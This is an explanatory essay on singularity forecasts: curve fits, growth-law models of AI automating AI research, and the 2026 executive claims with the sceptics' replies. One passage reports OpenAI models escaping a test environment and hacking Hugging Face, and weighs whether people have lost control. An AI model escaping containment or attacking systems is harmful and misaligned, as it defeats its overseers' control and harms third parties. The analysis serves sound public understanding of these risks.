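Sceptics have also fitted curves to AI progress. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) treat the history of AI as a sum of S-curves, one for each wave of research. They fitted the sum to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950 and checked it against the number of AI papers, using data up to 2023. On their curves, progress in the current wave is fastest around 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough. They conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

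The conclusion doesn't follow from this index, because it counts systems and papers. A new system adds one to the count whether it can work for two seconds or for a week. Researchers could also publish fewer papers while systems improve faster, or more without any improvement. METR's index has grown faster since 2024 than it did before. The forecast for the number of systems and papers may still prove correct, but it would be weak evidence of what the systems can do.

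*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) provides a more relevant test by fitting an S-curve to METR's own horizons. METR had said that such a fit puts the turning point far in the future, but the three researchers found it in the past, on 6 June 2025. They present their work as a plausible alternative that shows how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a rigorous forecast.

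An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the preprint's task set, the leading models released just before and after its inflection date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling is about 200 minutes. The preprint's data stop at a model released on 19 November 2025. Opus 4.5 came out five days later and had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, a result METR published before the preprint appeared in February 2026. The margin of error for Opus 4.5 included 200 minutes, but the margin for Opus 4.6 did not, since its lower end was 5 hours. The simple S-curve had therefore failed by about the time the preprint came out.

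The S-curve had looked better than METR's exponential because of how Ge and colleagues measured the fit. They compared squared errors in minutes, which were 27 for the S-curve and 340 for the exponential. On this measure, a 10% error for a model with a three-hour time horizon counts as 18 minutes, while missing GPT-2 by a factor of ten counts as less than a minute. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. METR had fitted the logarithms, which give equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair.

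Ge and colleagues' other model multiplies two S-curves, one for a system's basic ability and one for "reasoning", the trained habit of working through a problem step by step that OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in 2024. In this model, growth in basic ability begins to slow in November 2024 and growth in reasoning in June 2026. They prove for a simplified case that several S-curves starting at different times can together look like a single exponential. Growth levels off after the last curve begins to slow, unless another technology takes over.

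This model stays close to METR's old seven-month trend until July 2026 and then flattens. The old trend rises from just under three hours in November 2025 to about six and a half hours in July 2026. Since reasoning can at most double after its turning point, the ceiling is roughly 13 hours, plus any remaining growth in basic ability. Mythos Preview reportedly passed that level before the slowdown was due to begin, and the figure reported for Astra is about three times as high, so the forecast has failed as clearly as METR's error margins can show.

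Ge and colleagues said that progress would plateau "unless significant breakthroughs happen". They could now point to this condition, but they didn't define a breakthrough in advance, and they left others to judge how likely one was. Without a definition, the model fits both continued growth and a plateau.

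## Forecasts from models of AI improving AI

Most of the forecasts described so far extend a past trend, so a critic can always ask why the curve should keep its shape. Models of AI research start from a mechanism that Good suggested in 1965. If AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, progress speeds up further progress. The shape of the curve then follows from a few assumptions about research, and a reader can examine each one separately. That makes these models the best answer forecasters have to the charge that they are only fitting curves to past data.

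AI improving AI explains why progress might accelerate, but the strength of the acceleration depends on an exponent that researchers have to estimate from past data. Within the published range of estimates, the same model can reach infinity six months after AI takes over AI research, eight years after, or never.

### From research labour to a growth law

The usual model comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software, for example the number of AI researchers of a given ability that a fixed stock of computers can run. Let E be the effective amount of research labour. The model makes three assumptions:

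1. **More labour brings faster progress.** Progress is proportional to E^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work.
2. **Ideas get harder to find.** With the same amount of labour, the growth rate of A falls in proportion to 1/A^β as software improves.
3. **AI does all the research.** Better software then supplies proportionally more labour, so E = mA, where m is a constant.

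The first two assumptions give dA/dt = A^(1 − β)E^λ. Putting mA in place of E gives

dA/dt = m^λ A^(1 + λ − β) = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β and k = m^λ.

A becomes infinite at a finite date only if p is above 1, which requires λ to be larger than β. That means the labour supplied by better software must more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If p is 1, growth is exponential, and if p is lower, growth is slower than that. Kremer's model of population led to the same law, with people in place of programs.

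Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) made the best-known recent use of this law in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, which doesn't require anything to become infinite.

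The letter r means different things in different papers on this subject. Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent p. Both equal 1 at the threshold but can differ elsewhere. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the ratio is 2 and p is 1.5. The difference is easy to overlook with Chan and colleagues' central estimates, where the two are almost equal because β is close to 1.

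### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Those central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so p is 1.39. Doubling the research workforce multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, while doubling the quality of the software, A, roughly halves it. Under full automation, doubling A also doubles the workforce, so each doubling raises the rate of progress by 31% and takes 76% as long as the one before.

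Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability. In their model, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

They stop the calculation there. If continued, the same series reaches infinity after 19 months, less than two months later. They treat infinite progress as the point where the model breaks down, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. They also expect physical limits to bring the exponent below the threshold eventually. They therefore forecast a period of rapid acceleration that ends at some unknown level, a more careful claim than a date for infinity.

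The 17 months also start only when AI does all AI research. The model can't predict when that will be, so a calendar date still requires extrapolating a historical trend. Chan and colleagues use METR's time horizons, whose recent trend suggests that AI systems could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

### Where the exponent comes from

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated λ and β for three subfields of AI research by comparing the growth of software quality with the growth of research labour. They measured labour by counting people who had published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates of λ/β run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. The 90% ranges are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which progress would fade instead of accelerating. If β is 1.01 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the model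 would reach infinity in about eight years at the bottom of the third range and in less than six months at the top.

The central value of λ, 1.40, is odd. In the economic theory behind the model, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. A value of 1.40 would mean that they help one another so much that doubling their number far more than doubles their output. A more likely explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may count gains from larger computers as gains from software research, which would make the feedback look stronger than it is.

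The predicted date depends on λ even if the ratio λ/β is right. When progress is steady, λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software quality, so we can estimate the ratio from past data much better than either number. Suppose the ratio is 1.386, as in Chan and colleagues' central estimates, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Software quality in the model then becomes infinite after 19 months if λ is 1.40, nearly 26 months if λ is 1, and about four years if λ is 0.5.

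Other omissions could make the feedback stronger than the estimates suggest. Most of the estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its initial training. They also measure efficiency rather than ability. Ord calls the process in such models a "labour explosion" because it produces more AI researchers, not more intelligent ones. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Chan and colleagues similarly say that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

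The growth law also gives absurd results when the workforce changes suddenly. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens for a day's research. If the systems were as good as human experts and needed no more computing power than today's, they could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. If a company went from 5,000 researchers to 2 million, the bottom of that range, its labour would rise 400-fold. With λ at 1.40, progress would become about 4,400 times as fast, and the first doubling would take 45 minutes. The 17-month calculation avoids this because it starts from today's pace, but it is hard to see why a workforce of millions would start at that pace unless something else held it back.

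A shortage of computing power or training text might hold it back. If the computing power needed for experiments has to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. More efficient algorithms would not remove this obstacle, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training in the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some properties of large systems from very small experiments, so Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The supply of internet text will also grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, although AI systems can learn programming and mathematics from their own checked attempts. Unlike a fitted curve, each of these limits gives critics something specific to measure.

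### One doubling time, three dates

The date depends on what "doubles every 4.5 months" means, even if everyone agrees on the exponent. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes p = 1.39 from Chan and colleagues and finds that this phrase can give three different dates for reaching infinity. When growth accelerates, the growth rate at one moment and the time a whole doubling takes are no longer interchangeable.

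| Meaning of the 4.5 months | Growth rate at the start (% a month) | First doubling takes | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the starting speed, A would gain its own starting level in 4.5 months | 22 | 2.7 months | 11.5 months |
| At the starting growth rate, held constant, A would double in 4.5 months | 15.4 | 3.9 months | 16.7 months |
| The first doubling really takes 4.5 months | 13.5 | 4.5 months | 19.0 months |

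The middle row uses the most natural reading of a doubling time that researchers measured while growth was roughly exponential. Chan and colleagues' calculation uses the last row. Neither choice is wrong, but the longest wait is two thirds longer than the shortest, even though all three forecasts use the same law, exponent and "4.5 months" figure.

Li and colleagues also replaced smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random, more frequently as software improves. They kept the starting growth rate of the middle row. If each idea improves software by 1%, the model reaches infinity after 15.5 to 17.9 months with 90% probability. If each idea doubles software quality, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months, and if each improves it tenfold, 6.9 to 57 months. Nobody knows which size is realistic, and the size depends on what counts as one idea.

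As the event approaches, the forecast error in this model shrinks only in proportion to the time left. With ideas that double software quality, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and the typical error is always 37% of the time left. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development.

### A certain event with an infinite average wait

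Uncertainty about the exponent has a stranger effect. For smooth growth, the time to infinity is

T = 1/((p − 1)g),

where g is the growth rate at the start. With g at 15.4% a month, a p of 1.39 gives 16.7 months, a p of 1.1 gives 65 months, and a p of 1.01 gives 54 years. The wait is finite whenever p is above 1, but it has no upper limit as p approaches 1.

If p is equally likely to have any value between 1 and 2, an explosion is certain, but the average wait for it is infinite. There is a 5% chance that p lies between 1.05 and 1.1, where the wait is between 5.4 and 10.8 years, and a 2.5% chance that it lies between 1.025 and 1.05, where the waits are twice as long. The chance keeps halving and the waits keep doubling as the bands get closer to 1, so each of the infinitely many bands adds the same amount to the average.

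Li and colleagues prove that this happens whenever values of p just above the threshold are possible in this way, including when ideas arrive at random. In their example, which uses the first of the three ranges for λ/β, there is a 74% chance that p is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

Although the average wait is infinite, the explosion could still be soon, since half the waits are shorter than a year and a half. A forecaster who uses this model can't give an "expected date" in the sense of an average, but can give a median or a probability for a particular year. These also depend heavily on how likely the forecaster considers values of p close to 1, and current data can't reliably distinguish 1.01 from 1.1.

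### The time for one round of improvement

Under the growth law, research speeds up as soon as software improves. In practice, developers first have to train, test and deploy the improved system. Ord calls the time for one trip around this feedback loop the "generation time" and argues that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

A singularity requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, so if the rounds take times T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … must be finite. If no round can take less than a month, ten years contain at most 120 rounds, and 120 finite improvements can't produce an infinite one, however large they are. The rounds must become arbitrarily short, and quickly enough to keep the sum finite. The sum is finite if each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's forecast, but infinite if the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3,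 1/4 of a year and so on.

If the rounds shrink quickly enough, even adding the same fixed amount to A in every round leads to a singularity, because infinitely many rounds fit in a finite time. Ord therefore thinks models without a generation time make a singularity look easier to reach than it is.

The absence of a singularity is not much comfort, because growth can still be faster than any exponential. Suppose each round of improvement takes three months, the first doubles software quality, and every later round multiplies it by the square of the previous factor, so by 4, then 16, then 256. After one year, software is about 33,000 times as good. After two years, the factor is a number with 77 digits. No real system could improve that much, but the curve stays finite at every date.

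Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a version of Chan and colleagues' law in which improvements affect research only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity. With a delay of three months, growth eventually becomes double exponential. Solving their equation numerically from the 15.4% starting rate gives software about ten times as good after 16.7 months, when the law without a delay gives infinity.

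Both arguments assume that improvements have to pass through the slow loop. Li and colleagues' proof doesn't cover a system that also has an instantaneous source of feedback. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades and improving a model's initial training takes months, but an AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds. Companies can also improve the same model repeatedly without training a new one. Ord expects the short loops to run out of useful changes quickly if the model itself stays the same. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement, and measurements of how much companies gain from each kind of loop would be a better guide.

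Ord finds it more plausible that AI progress will go through stages than that it will run to infinity. In this scenario, progress is exponential while people do the research. It accelerates as automation shortens the time each generation of AI takes to develop, becomes exponential again at a much higher speed once that time can't get shorter, and then levels off. The middle stages could still be dangerous. If AI research ran at ten times its human speed, each year would bring a decade of progress, even though the shape of the curve hadn't changed. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report how long each generation takes.

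Developers could also slow the feedback deliberately by moving AI researchers to other work, such as safety. In Li and colleagues' calculations without a delay, moving a constant share of the workforce only postpones the singularity. If half the workforce is moved, the singularity takes 2.6 times as long to arrive. Moving a growing share can prevent it altogether. For example, growth becomes exponential if 47% of the workforce does other work when software is ten times better than today, and 85% does when it is a thousand times better.

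### How strong the feedback is in 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) try to measure the current strength of the feedback. They divide each feedback loop into links and ask by what percentage each link changes when the one before it changes by 1%. Multiplying these responses gives the strength of the loop, so one weak link can keep the whole loop weak. Their rough calculation suggests that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for acceleration to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

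This result is compatible with an exponent of 1.39, because that figure applies only after AI has taken over all the research. Until then, software that is 1% better supplies less than 1% more research labour. If it supplies s% more, the exponent becomes p = 1 + sλ − β. With the central estimates, p exceeds 1 only if s exceeds 0.72. The feedback could therefore be too weak to raise p above 1 today but strong enough later, even if λ and β stay the same.

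Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, describe their calibration as "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026). They say the most uncertain link is the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper also allows for AI systems that get better at AI research tests without getting better at other valuable work, in which case AI research could accelerate with little effect on most of the economy.

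The AI companies' own figures show rapid automation. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these estimates. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August, OpenAI was running AI agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human staff.

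None of these figures is the s in the formula, because code is only one part of research, and an agent that spends a day on a failed experiment adds as much running time as one that makes a discovery. If AI did that 26% of the existing work instantly and people still had to do the other 74%, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI systems also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, whose range starts at 1.3, is consistent with both 1.35 and a larger effect.

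Naam gives more weight to results on real tasks than to how much work companies hand over to AI. In September 2026 he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which would mean heavy use of AI had not yet made AI much better at research. But the success rates OpenAI reported up to October were rising, which doesn't fit his reading well. Its agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-eight-hour tasks, though, so his doubt about how much research they can take over remains reasonable.

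Among the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The companies' researchers see more of the evidence, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is fairly cautious. It states that no AI system can yet develop its own successor without people, and that such a system is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

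*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that models will become central to AI development but that progress will stay closer to linear than exponential. It argues that adding agents and computing power brings increasing repetition and loss. In the growth law, this amounts to a low λ, whereas the central estimate is 1.40. The two views predict different results when a company doubles the number of AI agents working on a problem, so companies could already test them by experiment.

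Waiting for evidence of acceleration could take too long. Li and colleagues calculated how soon an observer could distinguish accelerating from steady progress with at most a 5% chance of error. They assumed that the observer sees every new idea and knows in advance the starting rate and how much each idea would speed up the next. If each idea improves software by 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas, which take 6.6 months on average and leave about ten months before the model reaches infinity. If each idea doubles software quality, the observer needs only nine, but they take 17.3 months and leave less than two months. Real observers may have other clues, but they see only model releases, published papers and the figures that companies choose to disclose.

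## The claims of 2026 that the singularity has begun, and why people believe or doubt them

Models of AI research suggest that outsiders would have trouble recognising a real acceleration until it was well under way. In 2026 the heads of several technology companies nevertheless said that the singularity was close or had already begun. They offered no new measurements, and the claim that it had already begun is false under the usual definitions. That claim is plausible only if "singularity" means a gradual acceleration that AI itself contributes to, which is much less than most people mean by the word.

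Many people believed the 2026 announcements that the singularity had begun, and many others dismissed them at once. Research on expectations, religion and past predictions helps explain both reactions, although it can't settle whether the claim is true.

### What Hassabis, Altman and Musk said

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed the keynote of Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying that people would look back and realise that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Reece, 2026). Albergotti (2026) reports that Hassabis and his colleagues had debated the line "back and forth". In June he repeated it at Stanford, saying that people would see the present this way in ten years. He also said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster (Stanford Graduate School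 of Business, 2026).

Hassabis's "foothills" metaphor implies that the singularity hasn't arrived, and he didn't say how far away it is. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that in February he proposed testing for AGI by giving an AI system only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and checking whether it could derive Einstein's results of 1905. By October he expected AGI within two to three years, compared with three to five at the start of the year and five to ten before that. His test is very strict, since almost no physicist alive in 1905 could have passed it. It would also be hard to run, because a model trained only on texts from before 1901 would have far less to learn from than today's models.

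Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further. In an interview about how to start a company, the podcaster Ti Morse (2026, *Sam Altman*) asked him what drives the heads of technology companies. Altman answered that "we are now in the singularity, this is the moment", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. He added that AI had advanced along an exponential curve without a single tipping point. Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, takes him to mean a gradual change, unlike the sudden break depicted in science fiction.

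Altman had already written in June 2025, in an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", that humanity was "past the event horizon". His closest approach to a definition is that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", which is also true of the telephone and antibiotics. But the essay contains two forecasts that people can check. Altman expected AI systems to produce new scientific insights in 2026, and a proof described below is good evidence that he was right. He also wrote that 2027 "may see the arrival" of robots that do physical work, which The Indian Express reported as a forecast that such robots would be commonplace by 2027.

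Elon Musk has announced the singularity several times. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* mentions a post a few weeks before Altman's interview, and the Israeli news site Srugim describes another a few days after it. Musk's reason in the later post was that AI was already superhuman in many fields. But a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, and nobody has said how many fields AI must be superhuman in before the singularity has begun.

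Musk's latest announcement came on 22 November 2026, when he wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. He was replying to a post about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved it. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that Musk didn't identify the model he meant or present any specific evidence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, answered that there was still no car that could drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours.

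Because Altman hadn't defined "singularity", journalists supplied their own definitions. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported him as claiming that AI could now improve itself. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* defined the singularity as the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and then improves at a rate people can hardly predict or control. These are different claims, and neither is in Altman's words.

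### The sceptics' objections

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had said what they meant by the singularity and that, as far as he knew, nobody but him had asked. He tried several definitions and found that none fitted, since people can still switch the systems off and have not merged with machines, and the promised age of abundance has not begun. Current AI could do at most two of the ten things on a list he had drawn up for a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He also noted that companies which had boasted of replacing staff with AI were hiring again. That is weaker evidence, because companies can be slow to learn how to use even a very capable machine.

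Marcus also forecast that superintelligence would most likely not arrive this decade, nor would a single moment worth calling the singularity. The first part is testable, since his list gives at least a rough idea of what he would accept as superintelligence. The second has the same fault he found in Altman, because he is predicting the absence of something he thinks nobody has defined.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up", The Week reports. Earlier in the year he had said that AGI was already here, according to Srugim. The two statements are compatible only if a machine with general intelligence would not set off a singularity, and Good and Vinge thought it would.

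Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object that there is "no single ladder" on which machines are catching up with people. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. But it talks like a person, so people imagine a mind behind the words, which Riemer and Peter call "anthropomorphic seduction". They also point out that today's models don't learn while they run. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter say that a model that breaks into a system in a test is unchanged afterwards.

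This is a good argument against the idea of a program that rewrites itself into something cleverer overnight. It is less effective against the feedback loop that economists and AI researchers model, in which a company uses one AI system to help build the next. That loop can speed up even if no system changes after its release. The lack of a single scale of intelligence doesn't prevent it either, because a system that was excellent at AI research but bad at physical tasks could still accelerate AI research.

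The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to a black hole. An astronaut who crosses the event horizon can never return, yet everything still looks the same to them. Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of AI that improves itself, but says that current systems cannot keep learning on the job, so working with one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day".

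If Bostrom's comparison is right, life could look normal after the decisive point, so Marcus can't refute Altman by pointing to how little has changed. But Altman can't tell from his own experience that he has crossed the horizon either. An astronaut would have to calculate the horizon's position from the black hole's mass, and nobody has a comparable calculation for AI.

### The claim under each definition

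The next table tests the announcements against the meanings that forecasters and journalists have given the word.

| Meaning | What has to be true | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | A physical quantity becomes infinite | Impossible |
| Good's intelligence explosion | A machine far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity | Not yet |
| Vinge's limit of prediction | Models of the future stop working | No. Forecasts a few months ahead have often been fairly accurate |
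| Kurzweil's merger | People multiply their intelligence by joining with machines | No |
| Independent self-improvement | AI systems build their successors without people | No, though they do a growing share of the work |
| Loss of control | People can no longer stop AI development | No. Companies have stopped some of it themselves |
| Gradual acceleration | AI makes AI research faster | Probably yes |

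Altman's own forecast counts against his claim if the singularity is meant in Good's sense. Mint reports that he predicted AI would surpass human intelligence in most fields by 2030, which implies that it had not done so in 2026. LeCun's example of the self-driving car is less decisive here, because Good wrote about intellectual activities and driving is largely a physical skill. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is an intellectual activity, but it is only one of many, and a mathematician took part.

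The hack is the best evidence for a loss of control. Marcus replies that a person at OpenAI started the test, that the company had not switched on its usual safeguards, and that a physical firewall would have prevented the attack. This suggests that people could have kept control, but OpenAI had meant the test environment to contain its models, and it didn't. The incident shows that particular systems were poorly controlled, but not that people can no longer stop building them.

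Only the last row supports Altman. According to *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), the METR study that found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before also concluded that AI itself probably caused most of the current acceleration. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, accepts that a "gentler singularity" may be under way but sees no evidence of a runaway cycle.

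However, a gradual acceleration has no natural starting date. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for about half a century. If any contribution by machines to their own improvement counts, the singularity began no later than the 1970s, decades before Altman announced it. If only a large contribution counts, anyone who claims the singularity has begun must specify how large.

Philosophers have also argued that the concept is empty under any definition and that people would do better to abandon the word. Their argument covers three cases. If "singularity" has its literal, mathematical sense, it describes something that appears in formulas but probably never in nature. If it is a metaphor for radical change brought about by accelerating technology, the data don't support it, because they fit an S-curve equally well. If it has neither a literal nor a metaphorical sense, claims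 about it are meaningless and no observation could refute them.

The first branch is sound, and Ord and Kurzweil would accept it. The second proves too little, because a claim can have a clear meaning even when two curves fit the same data and nobody has established which is right. The argument also relies on Modis's view that growth in nature is always logistic, and several of his own S-curves levelled off far too early. Good's machine doesn't depend on a curve, since it either surpasses people at every intellectual activity or doesn't. Abandoning the word "singularity" would not make such a machine less likely. The argument is a good reason to replace the word with a description of the expected event.

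### Expectations that attract money and allies

Sociologists of technology have studied why bold forecasts spread even when the evidence for them is thin. They argue that expectations about the future change what people do now. In the 1990s, the Dutch researcher Harro van Lente described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Scientists or companies promise that a technology will do something remarkable. Funders set money aside for it, and competitors join in because they fear missing out. Eventually everyone measures progress against the promised result, and those who fall behind have to explain why.

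The sociologist Donald MacKenzie called Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip makers used the predicted doubling to plan their factories and products. Each company expected its competitors to keep to the schedule and invested enough to keep up with them. Kurzweil attributed the regularity of this progress to a law of evolution, but part of it may have come from companies planning around the same forecast.

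The same process may be happening in AI. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), argues that people who expect AI to transform society have a strong reason to develop it first, which puts pressure on everyone else. Vinge's 1993 paper listed this competition among the forces that would bring about the singularity. While a warning like the population forecast of 1960 might defeat itself, a singularity forecast could attract the investment it needs to come true.

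Expectations can also collapse. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* blames excessive optimism for AI's loss of research funding, which began soon after 1970 and lasted for decades. Funders can pay for computers and researchers, but this doesn't guarantee a discovery, and they withdraw when they are disappointed.

None of this requires anyone to lie. Altman made his remark in passing, on a podcast about founding companies, and may well have meant it. It became a headline because it was short and alarming, and because OpenAI had revealed the hack only days before. Marcus mocked such reporting as "CEO said a thing" journalism, but The Week then quoted his attack at length, which brought the claim to more readers.

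### The likeness to religious belief

Other researchers explain the fascination by comparing singularity forecasts with religious prophecies about the end of the world. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, did so in a 2008 article and a 2010 book, both called *Apocalyptic AI*. He found that popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others follow the same pattern as ancient Jewish and Christian texts. The writer feels out of place in the present world, expects a perfect world to replace it soon, and believes that people will receive new, purified bodies to live in it. In the technological version, the perfect world is digital and the new body is a computer that holds a copy of the mind. Geraci also argued that such promises help researchers win prestige and funding, which links his explanation to van Lente's.

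In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He and others repeated the novelist Ken MacLeod's joke that the singularity is a rapture for nerds. Popular Science observes that Vinge supported his scenario with science-fiction stories, much as a preacher quotes scripture. It adds that such stories usually skip the most important step, which is how the machine becomes intelligent. In Vinge's own novella *True Names*, a forgotten piece of security software slowly becomes intelligent while nobody is watching, and in the *Terminator* films the military computer simply "got smart".

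Kurzweil has said many things that his critics can use against him. When a documentary film-maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Fisher and Severini quote him as calling the singularity our "destiny", and report that he expects intelligence to spread from Earth until it fills the universe.

People who expect a singularity and want to make it go well often call themselves Singularitarians, and they reject the comparison to religious prophecy. Kurzweil replies that his forecasts come from data on the growth of computing and that his critics assume linear rather than exponential progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a statement of the movement's principles in 2000, described the singularity as a secular, non-mystical event that people would have to work to bring about. Soon afterwards he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine might not be benevolent. This worry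 is an important difference from most religious prophecies, in which the faithful can count on a good ending.

Fisher and Severini distinguish forecasters who believe that a transformation by AI is inevitable, including Vinge and Kurzweil, from those who consider it likely if certain conditions hold. Bostrom, for example, wrote in 2009 that present trends would have to continue and that superintelligence would have to be technically possible. The charge of religious thinking fits the first group much better, because its members treat the outcome as certain even where they can't explain how it will happen.

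The likeness can explain why the idea appeals to people who hope to escape death, but it can't show that the idea is wrong. Someone who longs for eternal life may still be right about the price of computing, which readers can check without knowing what that person hopes for.

### A date within one's own lifetime

Some critics accuse forecasters of choosing dates they can hope to live to see. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In his version, most favourable predictions about future technology fall at the latest date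 still within the predictor's lifetime.

The evidence for the law was an informal list of people from one institution. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested it on 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. If the law held, the dates should have clustered around the end of each predictor's expected life, but they were scattered widely, many well before that point and many well after. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s.

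The forecasters in the earlier cases don't fit the original version of the law either. Good turned seventy in 1986, Vinge in 2014 and Kurzweil in 2018, and none of them chose a date close to that birthday. Kelly's version fits slightly better. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029, the year of his forecast for human-level AI. He would be 97 in 2045, but he expects medicine to keep people alive much longer by then. If a forecaster may also predict how long people will live, almost any date can fall within the forecaster's lifetime, so the law excludes almost no forecast.

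Wishful thinking may still influence some forecasters. If it were the main cause, older forecasters would on average predict shorter waits than younger ones, because they have less time left. The predicted wait of 15 to 25 years in every period is easier to explain by the fact that such a date is close enough to interest an audience but far enough away that the forecaster will not have to answer for it for a long time.

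### Why people doubt

Doubters remember earlier predictions that failed, and Popular Science lists some of the best-known. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize, predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky of MIT reportedly said in 1970 that a machine with general intelligence was three to eight years away, although he later said he had been misquoted.

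These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, especially from people who work in the field. They are weaker evidence about whether the event will ever happen, because one would expect a long series of failed predictions whether it comes late or never comes. Simon's chess prediction was off by thirty years, but a computer did beat the world champion in 1997.

The article shows how quickly doubts can become outdated. In 2014 it quoted Naam as saying that AI was not moving towards general intelligence "in anyway" and that engineers were only building better specialised systems. His evidence was that IBM's quiz program Watson could not play chess or drive a car. This was a fair description at the time, but today a single language model can answer quiz questions, translate, write programs and help to prove theorems. The article also argued that building intelligent machines depended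 on understanding the human brain, but engineers have since managed largely without that understanding.

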